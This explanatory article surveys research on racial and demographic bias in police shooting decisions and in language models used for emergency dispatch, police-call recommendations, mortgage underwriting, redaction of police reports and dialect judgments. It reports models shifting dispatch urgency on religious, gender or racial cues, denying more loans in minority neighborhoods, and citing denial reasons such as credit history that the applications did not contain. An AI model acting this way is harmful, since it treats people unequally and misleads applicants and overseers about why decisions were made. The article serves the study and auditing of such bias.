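The player is equally biased in both rows, but the bias shows up mainly in mistakes when the player hurries and mainly in response time when the player is careful. A tester who looked only at the careful player's decisions would see a gap of about one percentage point and might conclude there was hardly any bias.

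Pleskac and colleagues note that trained officers often show racial bias in their response times rather than in their errors. *The Consequences of Race for Police Officers' Responses to Criminal Suspects* reports that officers new to a shooting simulation mistakenly shot unarmed Black suspects more often than unarmed white ones, but stopped doing so after extensive practice in which race did not predict who had a gun. Practice may not help officers under extra mental load, which erased its benefits in an experiment described in CU Boulder's *Psychologists explore cops' decision to shoot* (2021).

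Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin pooled 42 shooter studies in *Is the Evidence from Racial Bias Shooting Task Studies a Smoking Gun?* (2015). Participants were quicker to shoot armed Black targets than armed white ones (*d* = 0.13), slower to decide not to shoot unarmed Black targets (*d* = 0.11), and set a lower threshold for shooting Black targets (*d* = 0.19). All three effects are small, and the last is barely distinguishable from zero.

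In Mekawi and Bresin's paper, the target's race consistently affected response times and thresholds for shooting, as Pacific Standard's *Many Are Quicker to Shoot If the Target Is Black* explains. Higher rates of mistaken shootings of Black targets appeared in states with permissive gun laws. KBIA (2015), a Missouri public radio station, simplified these findings when the paper appeared, reporting that shooters were more likely to pull the trigger if the target was Black.

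### Milwaukee officers in a realistic simulator

Looking at still pictures and pressing buttons is very different from police work. In *Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator* (Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues, 2025), 659 Milwaukee officers used a realistic handgun to respond to videos. The videos averaged 25 seconds and covered eight situations, including a traffic stop, a domestic dispute and a shoplifting call.

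In one video, a driver stopped at night tells the officer he is getting his registration, reaches into the glove box, and pulls out either the registration or a gun. In the antagonistic version, he first curses at the officer for making him late for work.

Officers mistakenly shot unarmed Black suspects more often than unarmed white ones, but only when the suspects were not antagonistic. When they fired at a calm, unarmed suspect, they fired an average of 2.4 shots if he was Black and 1.6 if he was white. They reached for their guns equally often and equally early for both races. In the statistical model, the difference came from how officers processed the evidence once the object was visible, not from an initial readiness to shoot Black suspects.

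The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack considers this strong evidence of racial bias. In *Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson, & Gagnon (2025) find Evidence of Racial Bias*, a Replication Index blog post he wrote with ChatGPT, he says officers were about 1.5 times as likely to shoot a calm, unarmed suspect if the suspect was Black (confidence interval about 1.0 to 2.0). He also points out that the team collected these data in 2017. Two of its members, Johnson and Cesario, published papers in 2019 that played down racial disparities in police shootings, and they later retracted one of them. Schimmack accuses the two of leaving out evidence against their claims.

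His complaint about disclosure seems fair. But the 2019 papers analyzed records of real fatal shootings, so a simulator result doesn't refute them, although it does count against any sweeping claim that officers aren't biased. James and colleagues have reported the opposite pattern and argue for a "reverse racism effect", in which officers are more hesitant to shoot Black suspects.

There is also some doubt about whether race caused the difference. Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues' *Supplemental Materials for Modeling Police Officers' Deadly Force Decisions* shows that one Black actor and one white actor played the calm suspect in each of the eight situations. The finding therefore depends on eight pairs of men, who may have differed in how suddenly they moved or how clearly they showed the object, and testing more officers can't rule this out.

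The team allowed for differences between actors in its analysis, which is partly why its estimate is so imprecise. It also found that suspects' behavior in particular situations may explain part of the racial difference.

The team had not expected the result. They estimated that a repeat of the study would have an 81% chance of finding the same pattern, but this calculation assumes the original estimate is about right, so it isn't independent support for the result.

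Schimmack calls the calm encounters ambiguous, which would fit the theory of aversive racism. But an encounter with an antagonistic suspect who reaches into his jacket is just as ambiguous, and his hostility gives the officer a non-racial reason to shoot, so the theory could just as easily have predicted more bias against antagonistic suspects.

### Eleven language models as police dispatchers

An officer's decision to shoot often follows a 911 call. Dispatchers decide how urgent the call is, and their judgment affects what officers expect to find. In 2021, Simpson and Orosco analyzed 515,155 calls and found that dispatchers' classifications were right for 93% of incidents in progress but only 83% of other incidents. In 2025, Shinjini Pandey reported racial bias in dispatchers' decisions.

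*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models are biased in the same task, and cites both studies as background. Some American call centers already use AI to sort non-emergency calls, partly because they are short of staff.

Guey and colleagues told eleven models to act as police dispatchers and classify written transcripts of invented calls. The instructions told the models to consider only the incident and any danger. The answer had to be one of five levels, adapted from a system that American dispatchers use:

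- OMEGA (1): no officer needed.
- ALPHA (2): routine follow-up.
- BRAVO (3): a past crime, or a possible danger that nobody witnessed.
- DELTA (4): violence in progress or just over, so officers must go immediately.
- ECHO (5): a rare danger that requires specialists.

The fifteen pairs of calls included five each for religion, gender and race. In the religion pairs, one version mentioned a turban, hijab, kufi or Muslim name, and the other had no such cue. In the gender pairs, a caller, victim or suspect was female in one version and male in the other. In the race pairs, the caller described the suspect as a Black man in one version and did not mention race in the other.

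Each model classified both versions thirty times in English and thirty times in Mandarin, giving 15 × 2 × 11 × 2 × 30 = 19,800 answers. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Their developers have since replaced most of these.

Six of the pairs described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage situation. The models rated these calls DELTA almost regardless of the cue, and the average shift between versions was only 0.015 levels. In the other nine pairs, which described situations such as loitering or a bag left in a subway station, the average shift was 0.207 levels, equivalent to moving about one call in five by one level. Guey and colleagues divided the calls this way when they presented the results, which makes their significance test for the difference less convincing, but the six calls clearly have violence in progress in common.

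Ambiguity explains part of this pattern, though the scale may also contribute. The models had little reason to choose ECHO, so a call already rated DELTA could hardly be rated any higher. A dispatcher might still treat two DELTA calls differently, for instance by sending more officers to one.

The average shift, ignoring direction, was 0.193 levels for religion, 0.117 for gender and 0.082 for race. Three extreme results, all for a man with a backpack standing near a monument, account for about a quarter of the religion total. Without them, the religion average would be about 0.15, still the largest of the three.

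The shifts also varied by language. The average gender shift was 0.079 in English and 0.154 in Mandarin, while the race shift was 0.109 in English and 0.055 in Mandarin. An agency that serves callers in several languages therefore can't rely on a test in only one of them.

### When the cue lowered the urgency

The direction of the shift depended on the call, as the table shows. Positive numbers mean the cue made the model treat the call as more urgent.

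| Call | Cue | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man abandons a bag in the subway | Muslim dress or name | +0.385 | +0.227 |
| Man loiters near a monument | Muslim dress or name | −0.233 | −0.261 |
| Caller followed home at night | Caller is a woman, not a man | +0.267 | +0.368 |
| Caller followed home at night | Suspect is a Black man | −0.220 | −0.110 |
| Drunk man harasses people outside a bar | Suspect is a Black man | +0.116 | +0.062 |

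Claude lowered the urgency of the monument call by 1.7 levels in English and 2 in Mandarin, and DeepSeek lowered it by 1.5 in Mandarin. A model that simply associated Muslims with terrorism would have raised the urgency of both the monument and bag calls. The Mandarin average is negative only because of Claude and DeepSeek. The other nine models raised the urgency by an average of about 0.07 levels.

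The most surprising result involves a call about a Black man following someone home. Seven of the eleven models treated the English version of this call as less urgent when the caller gave the suspect's race, whereas human dispatchers have shown bias in the other direction. It is hard to say whom this shift favors, because a lower priority might spare an innocent man an encounter with armed officers but also makes the caller wait longer for help.

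The higher priority for women may have another explanation. A woman followed at night may face a greater risk of sexual assault than a man would, so her gender could be relevant to the danger. The instructions didn't mention such risks, and the audit doesn't establish which priority level is correct.

### What the dispatch audit compared

Guey and colleagues say they adapted the method of Bertrand and Mullainathan, who compared Black-sounding names with white-sounding ones. But for their race pairs, Guey and colleagues compared "a Black man" with no description at all, so it is impossible to tell whether the models reacted to the man being Black or to the mention of any race.

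Suppose "a white man" would also have lowered the urgency of the call by 0.22 levels, perhaps because a caller who can describe the suspect sounds less panicked. The models would then treat Black and white suspects identically. If "a white man" would have lowered it by 0.40, they would be treating Black suspects as more dangerous, although the audit appears to show the reverse. The racial difference is

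(score for "a Black man" − score for no description) − (score for "a white man" − score for no description),

and the audit measures only the first half. The religion pairs have a similar problem, because they compare Muslim dress with no description of clothing. A third version of each call would solve both problems. The gender pairs don't need one, since they compare women directly with men.

The thirty repetitions of each call are also less informative than they seem. Guey and colleagues set every model to choose its most probable answer, so identical requests should nearly always get the same response. They varied each call by adding one of ten pairs of opening and closing phrases, such as "Hi, can you hear me?" and "Okay, that is all," and used each pair three times. Each call therefore had only about ten distinct versions, all describing the same incident.

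Counting every answer three times makes the standard error too small by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. The published *p*-value for the Black man who follows the caller home is 0.001 in English. A rough correction raises it to about 0.06, and the *p*-value for the bar call rises from 0.002 to about 0.07. (Both corrections ignore the fact that the two versions always shared the same opening and closing phrases, which could make a proper paired test more sensitive.)

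Another approach is to count each model once and compare how many moved up with how many moved down, much as McNemar's test does with changed decisions. For the Black man who follows the caller home, seven models moved down in English and at most one moved up. A split at least as uneven as seven to one would happen by chance about 7% of the time. For the abandoned bag, nine models moved up and one moved down, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

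The evidence is therefore stronger for the bag result than for the racial one. Even this count applies only to these particular calls, and one call about an abandoned bag can't represent every ambiguous call that involves a Muslim. An agency could learn more from testing fifty different calls once each than from testing five calls thirty times each.

### Older models and home-surveillance videos

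In an earlier study, *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) used real videos instead of invented calls. They showed GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet still images from 928 videos that owners of Amazon Ring doorbell cameras had shared online. They asked the models whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether someone should call the police. These models are now several generations old.

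The models' answers about whether there was a crime often didn't match their answers about whether to call the police. Gemini never said there was a crime, but it recommended calling the police in 46% of its responses. Even when the people who labeled the videos saw no crime, Gemini and Claude recommended calling the police about 40% of the time.

Jain and colleagues then estimated how several features affected the recommendation to call the police, allowing for the activity in the video and the time of day. Darker skin had no significant effect for GPT-4 or Claude, and lowered the rate for Gemini by 6 percentage points. They estimated that GPT-4 would recommend calling the police about 13 points less often in a neighborhood where 80% of residents are white than in one where 40% are, and Gemini about 6 points less often. The estimate for Claude was in the same direction but was not significant.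 The models were not given the videos' locations, so their recommendations must have depended on something visible in the videos.

Jain and colleagues suspect that developers worked harder on skin-tone bias because it was a well-known problem. A tester who changed only the person in the video would have missed the effect of the neighborhood.

However, the videos weren't matched pairs, and neighborhoods differ in many ways besides the race of their residents. GPT-4 also refused to answer about 81% of the time, and more often in neighborhoods with fewer white residents, which may have distorted its result. A simpler comparison gave a different result for Gemini. When a video did show a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police more often in mostly white neighborhoods (65%) than in others (52%).

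### The shooter task for vision models

Models that can interpret images could play Correll and colleagues' game directly, but no published study appears to have tried this. The closest study is Fraser and Kiritchenko's *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), which used AI-generated images of the same scene with a Black or white man or woman.

In one scene, a person could be about to play baseball or commit violence. The model mPLUG-Owl described the scene as threatening with each of the four people shown in it, but mentioned possible gang violence only for the Black man. It also falsely reported a handgun in the Black man's version and a knife in the white woman's. One model's descriptions of one scene don't show how often such mistakes happen.

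Researchers have only recently begun to test video models on police footage. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) ran four systems on 27 recordings from British officers' body cameras. Of the events the best system reported, 13.6% had no support in the recording. Such an error could be as serious as reporting a gun that wasn't there. They did not label anyone's race or gender, so the results can't show whether the systems make more of these errors about some groups than others.

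A shooter task for machines would need pictures that are hard to interpret. Correll and colleagues produced errors by giving participants less time to respond. A tester could instead blur the image or partly hide the object until the model begins to confuse phones with guns. AI-generated images would also allow true matched pairs, with the same pose and object but a different race.

### Whether a model can be rushed

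Making a model answer immediately, without reasoning first, is a more obvious counterpart to time pressure than blurring an image, which only makes the task harder. The best evidence on this comes from a test of word associations.

In the human version, the Implicit Association Test, people sort words and faces as fast as they can. If someone sorts faster when "flower" shares a key with "pleasant" than with "unpleasant", researchers infer that the person associates flowers with pleasant things. A program has no comparable reaction time, so early tests of language software measured how close two words were in the software's numerical representation of language, according to the survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025). Researchers later switched to using written requests.

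Xuechunzi Bai, who also led the Toma City experiment, developed one such request with other colleagues. They introduced it in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) and published the final version in 2025. The model gets a shuffled list of words, half about careers and half about family, and must write "Ben" or "Julia" after each one. The score is

(share of career words paired with Ben) + (share of family words paired with Julia) − 1.

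The bias score is 1 if the model follows the stereotype every time, 0 if it shows no preference and −1 if it always does the opposite. With seven words of each kind, a model that gives Ben three career words and Julia five family words scores 3/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.14. Bai and her colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found significant bias in the expected direction for 15 of them, including one about race and weapons. The same models had shown little bias when asked directly.

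The score measures how consistently a model follows a stereotype, which may differ from how strong the association is. If a model rates Julia only slightly more fitting for each family word but always picks the better fit, it follows the stereotype every time.

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran this test with and without reasoning. They used the 15 stereotypes for which Bai and her colleagues had found bias, with fifty runs for each model and setting.

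| Models | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Claude went from following the stereotype for about 79% of words to about 59%. The changes for Gemini and Llama were not significant. Across all the models, reasoning had the largest effect on associations between race and guilt, and almost no effect on associations between skin tone and good or bad qualities.

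It is reasonable to treat a model's lack of reasoning as a form of haste. A short deadline makes people decide on less evidence, and an immediate answer skips the steps in which a model might notice and correct a stereotype. *Could you be wrong* (2025) points out that researchers call these biases implicit partly because the model may write nothing except the word pairs. A dispatch center also needs answers within seconds, so it has a reason to turn reasoning off for the same decisions that people have to rush.

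But haste makes people worse at the whole task. In the shooter game, the shorter deadline raised the overall error rate from about 5% to 12%. Apsel and Jones tested whether reasoning has a similarly general effect on models by using words without social meaning. The neutral word "cause", for example, often appears near bad things, as in "cause damage", while "restore" often appears near good ones. The models made the same associations, and reasoning did not significantly change them. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may help a model apply what its developers taught it about social bias. If so, a model without reasoning lacks a specific correction, and comparing it to a rushed person is misleading.

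The results also vary too much between models to support a general rule. The OpenAI comparison is the weakest, because GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models and may differ in ways other than reasoning. Llama, which has no reasoning setting, was only told to think step by step. And in Karvonen and Marks's hiring test, Claude Sonnet 4 was biased even though it reasoned at length.

A lower score on word associations may also be a poor guide to a system's decisions. *Towards a Process-level Understanding of Correspondence among Indirect Measures* (Laukenmann and Calanchini, 2025) reviews research showing that even in people, the Implicit Association Test and the shooter task agree poorly. To find out whether reasoning makes its system fairer, a dispatch center would have to test the system on calls.

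Such a test could borrow the shooter task's measure of response time as well as its deadline. When people had 850 milliseconds to respond, they made few errors but still showed bias in how long they took. A tester could similarly record how much a model writes before it decides. If the model gives two versions of a call the same priority but consistently reasons longer about one, the extra reasoning may be correcting a bias that would affect the decision under a tighter limit on reasoning length. The tester could then lower that limit in steps and check whether errors increase equally for both versions.

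## Mortgage underwriting and neighborhood as a proxy for race

Many American neighborhoods are segregated, so an address is often a good clue to a resident's race. A lender who never asks about race can still turn away most Black applicants by refusing to lend where they live, a practice known as redlining. Neighborhood is therefore a proxy for race, a feature that carries information about it. A test that changes only the applicant's name can't reveal this kind of bias.

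### How lenders treat applicants and neighborhoods

Researchers have tested mortgage lenders much as they tested employers. For the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the Urban Institute sent pairs of equally qualified people, one white and the other Black or Hispanic, to ask lenders in Los Angeles and Chicago about home loans. *Other Things Being Equal* (Turner, Godfrey and colleagues, 2003) reports that the Black and Hispanic testers received less information and assistance than the white testers, though the overall pattern in Los Angeles was not statistically distinguishable from equal treatment. HUD (2002) emphasized that most people who asked about a loan were treated equally.

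The testers never applied for a loan, so their experience doesn't show whether lenders approve applications unequally. Official records do show large gaps. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 figures for conventional home purchase loans, which lenders denied to 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants. It also cites research at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, which found that racial disparities persist after accounting for credit score, income, debt and loan size.

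The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation that implements it. Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.2*, the ban also covers "the race of other residents in the neighborhood" of the property. A lender therefore may not reject a white applicant because the house is on a mostly Black street.

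The law is less settled on neutral rules that happen to disadvantage a group (disparate impact). In April 2026, the CFPB changed its regulation to forbid a neutral criterion only when the lender uses it as a proxy, intending to favor or harm a group. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that two organizations sued in October over the change. Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and state laws (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026). HUD has proposed removing its disparate-impact rules under that act and leaving the question to the courts.

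### One applicant, two neighborhoods

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether language models react to a neighborhood's racial makeup when they decide on mortgages. They used real applications from 2023 in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas, and built each matched pair in four steps:

1. They took an application for a home in a minority census tract, meaning one that was at least half Black, at least half Hispanic or at least 30% Asian.
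2. They looked for tracts in the same metropolitan area that were at least 70% white and less than 20% Hispanic.
3. Among these, they chose the tract whose income was closest to the original tract's, and dropped the application if no tract came within 10%.
4. They gave the model the application twice, once with the original tract's figures and once with the white tract's. The applicant's income, debts, loan amount and loan-to-value ratio stayed the same.

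This produced 8,373 pairs. Four models judged both versions under four sets of instructions, for a total of 267,936 evaluations (8,373 × 2 × 4 × 4). Real lenders had denied all of these applications, so the pool should contain many doubtful cases, which suits a stress test. However, the gaps may not apply to applicants with strong finances.

The baseline prompt had no instruction about bias. The second prompt told the model to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and not to discriminate. The third told it to ignore the neighborhood's demographics and other characteristics. The fourth told it to act as a fair lending examiner and warned that letting neighborhood demographics influence a decision would be illegal. The table shows how much higher the approval rate was for the white-tract version, in percentage points, averaged over fifteen combinations of state and minority group.

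| Instructions | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Obey the law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore the neighborhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

With the baseline prompt, three of the four models denied the minority-tract version significantly more often in most of the fifteen combinations. The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Llama-3.1-8B, which denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic tracts in New York but 34.0% of the same applications with a white tract's figures. On the scale used for the hiring tests, this is a shift of about half a standard deviation, compared with 0.30 for the largest shift from a name in those tests.

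These averages give the 44 pairs from Black tracts in California as much weight as the 1,690 from Hispanic tracts there. Weighting every pair equally lowers Llama-3.1-8B's average gap from 12.0 to 10.4 points but does not change the order of the models.

Telling the model to ignore the neighborhood worked best. It roughly halved the gap for Llama-3.1-8B and slightly reduced it for two other models, but Qwen's gap rose by half a point. The examiner role increased the gap in three models. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a lender can't rely on such instructions, which fits what Karvonen and Marks found in hiring. However, Agarwal's team tried only one wording of each instruction and used a different chat format from the one these models were trained on, which may have made the instructions less effective.

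### What the denial reasons reveal

American lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons. The models chose their reasons from nine standard codes, including debt-to-income ratio, credit history, collateral, insufficient cash, incomplete application and "other". Agarwal and colleagues compared the reasons only in pairs where the model had denied both versions, so that both sides of the comparison had the same applicants.

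Mistral's results show how approval rates can miss a disparity. For Hispanic tracts in New York, Mistral denied both versions at the same rate, 20.9%, but it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for denying the minority-tract version and 2.56 for the white-tract version. It cited "other" in 51.3% of the minority-tract denials and 7.7% of the white-tract ones, or about 40 and 6 of 78 pairs. Even with this small sample, McNemar's statistic would be at least 23, far above the significance threshold of 3.84.

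An applicant who learns that their debts are too high can pay some off, or dispute the figure if it is wrong, but an applicant whose only stated reason for denial is "Other" has nothing specific to fix or dispute.

Some of the reasons the models gave for denials had no basis in the application. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model further trained on financial text, cited credit history in 57.9% of denials for Hispanic tracts in Illinois and 49.6% for the matching white tracts, although the applications contained no credit information. Qwen cited an incomplete application in 78.1% of denials for Black tracts in Illinois and 66.7% for the white tracts, although both versions had the same fields.

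The codes, like the explanations in Karvonen and Marks's hiring test, may not show what caused a decision. They still matter because a lender might pass them on to the applicant.

Counting reasons isn't enough either, because a lower count can reflect vaguer reasons rather than an advantage. When the prompt told Qwen to obey the law, it gave fewer reasons for Black tracts in Illinois than for white ones (4.39 and 5.21), but it had replaced specific reasons with "other", which it cited in 68.1% of the Black-tract denials and 41.7% of the white-tract ones.

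Agarwal and colleagues' results are more mixed than the general effect of anti-bias prompts they describe. With the baseline prompt, "other" was significantly more common for the minority tract in 20 of 60 comparisons, which covered four models and fifteen combinations. The number rose to 35 when the prompt said to obey the law and to 29 when it included the examiner role, but fell to 15 when it said to ignore the neighborhood.

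They also compared the models' reasons with the real lenders' using the Jaccard similarity. This is the number of reasons that appear on both lists divided by the number that appear on at least one. If a lender cited only debt and a model cited debt, collateral and "other", the similarity would be 1/3. The averages ranged from 0.21 to 0.40, so the models' reasons matched the lenders' poorly.

The models don't seem to have simply copied lenders' habits. Three of them cited collateral more often for minority tracts, whereas the Minneapolis research found that lenders cite it less often for applicants of color than for comparable white applicants. However, lenders use "other" more often for applicants of color, and some of the models used it more often for minority tracts.

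### Whether the difference is racial

A lender has a legitimate interest in what a house would sell for if the borrower stopped paying, and the neighborhood affects that price. Agarwal and colleagues matched tracts on income but not on home values, so the gap might seem to reflect property values rather than race.

However, the models were given only two numbers about each tract, its income relative to the metropolitan area and its minority share, and had to infer anything else about the neighborhood from those. The minority share therefore very likely caused most of the gap. It is less clear whether the models responded to race itself or used it to infer something else, such as home values.

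To separate these explanations, a tester would have to hold several things fixed:

- **Tract income.** The two versions could differ by up to 10%. If white tracts are generally richer, the closest match will more often be slightly richer than slightly poorer, which would favor the white version. Giving both versions the same income figure would solve this.
- **The housing market.** The tester could state home values, recent price changes and foreclosure rates, and make them identical in both versions. If a gap of 10 points then shrank to 2, the model had probably been using race to guess about the market. If it stayed at 10, the market would be a poor explanation.
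- **The rest of the applicant's file.** The public records omit credit scores, savings and employment history. With so little to go on, a model may rely more on the neighborhood than it would with a complete application.

It would also help to run a placebo test that changes an irrelevant number, such as the tract's identification code. The models always chose the most probable word, so rerunning an identical application should give the same answer, but changing any digit might still flip a close decision. The placebo would show how often this happens. Such flips could explain some of the individual decisions that changed, but not a one-sided gap of 20 points.

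The denial reasons also provide some evidence. A guess about home values might lead a model to cite collateral, but it doesn't explain why Qwen more often called an application incomplete.

The audit also can't show whether models treat Black, Hispanic and Asian neighborhoods differently, although Agarwal and colleagues report larger gaps for the first two. The prompt gave only each tract's total minority percentage, so the models didn't know which groups lived there. Tracts counted as Asian if at least 30% of residents were Asian, so the gap may be smaller there only because their total minority share was closer to that of the white tracts. The prompt didn't name the state either, so the large gaps in New York must come from differences in the applicants' finances or the tract figures.

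It may not matter legally why a model reacted to the minority share. A lender who uses the neighbors' race to predict home values is still denying loans because of the neighbors' race, and the CFPB's comment makes no exception for accurate predictions. Under that comment, the minority share is itself a forbidden reason for denying a loan, although Agarwal and colleagues describe it as a neutral variable standing in for race. A lender who used actual price trends would be in a stronger position but might still face a disparate-impact claim.

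There is also a moral objection to using even an accurate proxy, because two applicants with the same finances get different decisions depending on who lives near the house they want to buy. The prediction may also be partly self-fulfilling. If lenders avoid a neighborhood where they expect prices to fall, fewer people can buy there, and prices may fall.

### How far the results extend to larger models

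All four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and at least three date from 2024. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test larger or proprietary models, which they acknowledge lenders are more likely to use.

Other evidence about model size is mixed. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring test, the larger Gemma-3 model had a narrower racial gap than the smaller one, but in Wu and colleagues' hiring game, larger models sorted groups more. A 2024 study by Donald Bowen and colleagues found racial disparities in mortgage decisions by GPT-4 Turbo, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, but the researchers stated the applicant's race directly.

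Model size is a poor predictor of the average gap, because these four models are nearly the same size but their average gaps range from 0.6 to 12.0 points. The audit shows that a model can react strongly to a neighborhood's racial makeup, but the audit's figures are not estimates for the models a lender would use today.

### Removing race from police reports

A lender could prevent the bias in this audit by deleting the two lines about the neighborhood, which would make both versions identical. But real mortgage files contain an address, and a model might infer the neighborhood's racial makeup from it. Deleting explicit information about race therefore helps only if the model can't infer it from the rest of the file.

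California prosecutors have the same problem. A 2022 state law requires them to make an initial charging decision from a police report that omits race, names and skin color. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) evaluate bc2, a program they built to redact these reports. It uses GPT-4.1 to find the narrative sections and replace race-related details with labels such as "Suspect 1". It also removes locations, hairstyles, and hair and eye color, which the law doesn't require. Prosecutors used it for at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

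Walia and colleagues first checked whether bc2 removed what it was supposed to. They collected police reports from across the country, selected 1,067 with longer narratives, and had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, search the redacted versions for anything bc2 had missed. In 3.3% of the narratives, bc2 had left in at least one detail that the law requires prosecutors to hide. The figure rose to 6.7% when they also counted locations and the other details that bc2 targets.

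An earlier version had failed on 30.0% of narratives, partly because it missed abbreviations like "B/M" for a Black man. Walia and colleagues acknowledge that the new figure may be too optimistic because they improved the system using errors they found in the same reports. They corrected GPT-5.5's judgments using human reviews of 103 documents, but only 25 were as long as the narratives in the main test. At a failure rate of 3.3%, a reviewer would expect about one failure among those 25.

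In the fifteen offices that gave reasons for failed blind reviews, prosecutors could not complete 3,680 reviews because they already knew about the case or had seen identifying information, and 1,138 because the redaction had missed something.

### How well a model can still guess race

Even perfect redaction leaves clues, such as the suspect's clothing, car or way of speaking. Walia and colleagues measured how much these clues reveal, using 1,445 reports that recorded the race of a single arrested person:

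1. A language model, grok-4.3, read each report and rated many kinds of clue separately, from 0 (strong evidence that the person was white) to 100 (strong evidence that the person was not). Most other models they tried were reluctant to give strong ratings.
2. A statistical model learned to predict from these ratings whether the person was white. For each prediction, it learned only from the other reports.
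3. To simulate redaction, Walia and colleagues left out the ratings for the clues that a redactor would remove, and repeated the prediction.

The predictions were scored by AUC. Given two reports from the same county, one about a white person and one about a non-white person, the AUC is the chance that the model correctly ranks the second person as more likely to be non-white. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

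| Information available | AUC | Share of the removable signal that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | 0.821 | 100% |
| After the redaction that the law requires | 0.702 | 59% |
| After bc2's redaction | 0.627 | 34% |
| Only basic facts, such as the offense and county | 0.529 | 0% |

The last column treats the basic facts as a floor, because a prosecutor has to know them. After the legally required redaction, the AUC is 0.702, which is 0.173 above the floor of 0.529. bc2 lowers the AUC to 0.627, removing 0.075, or about 43% of that gap. This suggests that the law doesn't require redacting some important clues, especially locations, so an office could comply with it fully and still not have race-blind charging.

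The test has two weaknesses that could push the results in opposite directions. The model saw the full report when it rated the clues, so a name might have influenced its rating of, say, the person's clothing. That would make the remaining clues look more informative than they are. On the other hand, dropping the ratings assumes perfect redaction, but bc2 sometimes misses a detail. Running the test on the redacted text would address both problems.

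Failing to predict race from a report is also weak evidence that the report conceals race, unless the prediction method is good. Walia and colleagues tried a second method, which converted each full report into a list of numbers and trained a model to predict race from the numbers. It scored only 0.673, even though the reports included names and any mentions of race. If they had used only this method, the full reports would have seemed to reveal less about race than the legally redacted ones do in the table. An experienced local prosecutor might also notice clues that the better method missed.

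Removing every clue to race isn't realistic, because some clues are also evidence. A prosecutor may need a witness's exact words even if the dialect suggests the speaker's race. Walia and colleagues warn that if most people arrested in a county belong to one disadvantaged group, prosecutors may assume that every suspect whose race is redacted does too, and treat everyone equally harshly. They recently finished a randomized trial of how race-blind charging affects decisions, which should provide better evidence of whether it makes charging fairer.

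A lender could adapt this test to mortgages by removing the race-related fields and training a model to predict each applicant's race from the rest of the file. Accurate predictions would show that the file still contained information about race, but not whether the underwriting model used it. To find that out, the lender would need to compare the underwriting model's decisions on pairs of applications that are identical except for one of the details that best predict race.

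## Dialect and other indirect signs of identity

A person's writing can still suggest their race after their name and race are removed from a file. Many Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect with its own grammar, in which "be" can describe a habit and "finna" means "about to". Some speakers aren't Black, but listeners identify speakers of the dialect as Black more often than would be expected by chance. A language model might also associate the dialect with Black people and judge the writer accordingly.

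### One sentence in two dialects

Linguists study attitudes to dialects by playing recordings in two dialects and asking listeners to judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted this method to text in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). Without mentioning race, they gave a model a sentence such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", or its standard English version with "I am", and asked what a person who says this tends to be. They measured how likely the model was to continue with words like "intelligent" or "lazy".

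They mainly used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English translation. They also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects, since people who speak differently often write about different things, and the results were similar. They tested twelve versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4, so the findings describe older models.

The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) lists the adjectives each model favored. When asked about Black people directly, GPT-4 most favored "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For speakers of African American English, its top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

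The models also matched speakers to jobs. The jobs they linked most strongly to standard English mostly require a degree, such as psychologist, professor and economist. Those they linked most strongly to African American English included cook, soldier, guard and singer.

In a mock trial, the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When the models had to choose between life and death for defendants who had committed murder, they chose death for 27.7% of users of African American English and 22.8% of users of standard English. On the scale used for the hiring tests, these gaps correspond to shifts of roughly 0.18 and 0.15 standard deviations, slightly more than the 0.13 that names produced in GPT-3.5-turbo. No court would decide a case on one tweet, so we can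 learn from these figures what the models associated with the dialect, but little about how much it would affect their decisions if they also had real evidence.

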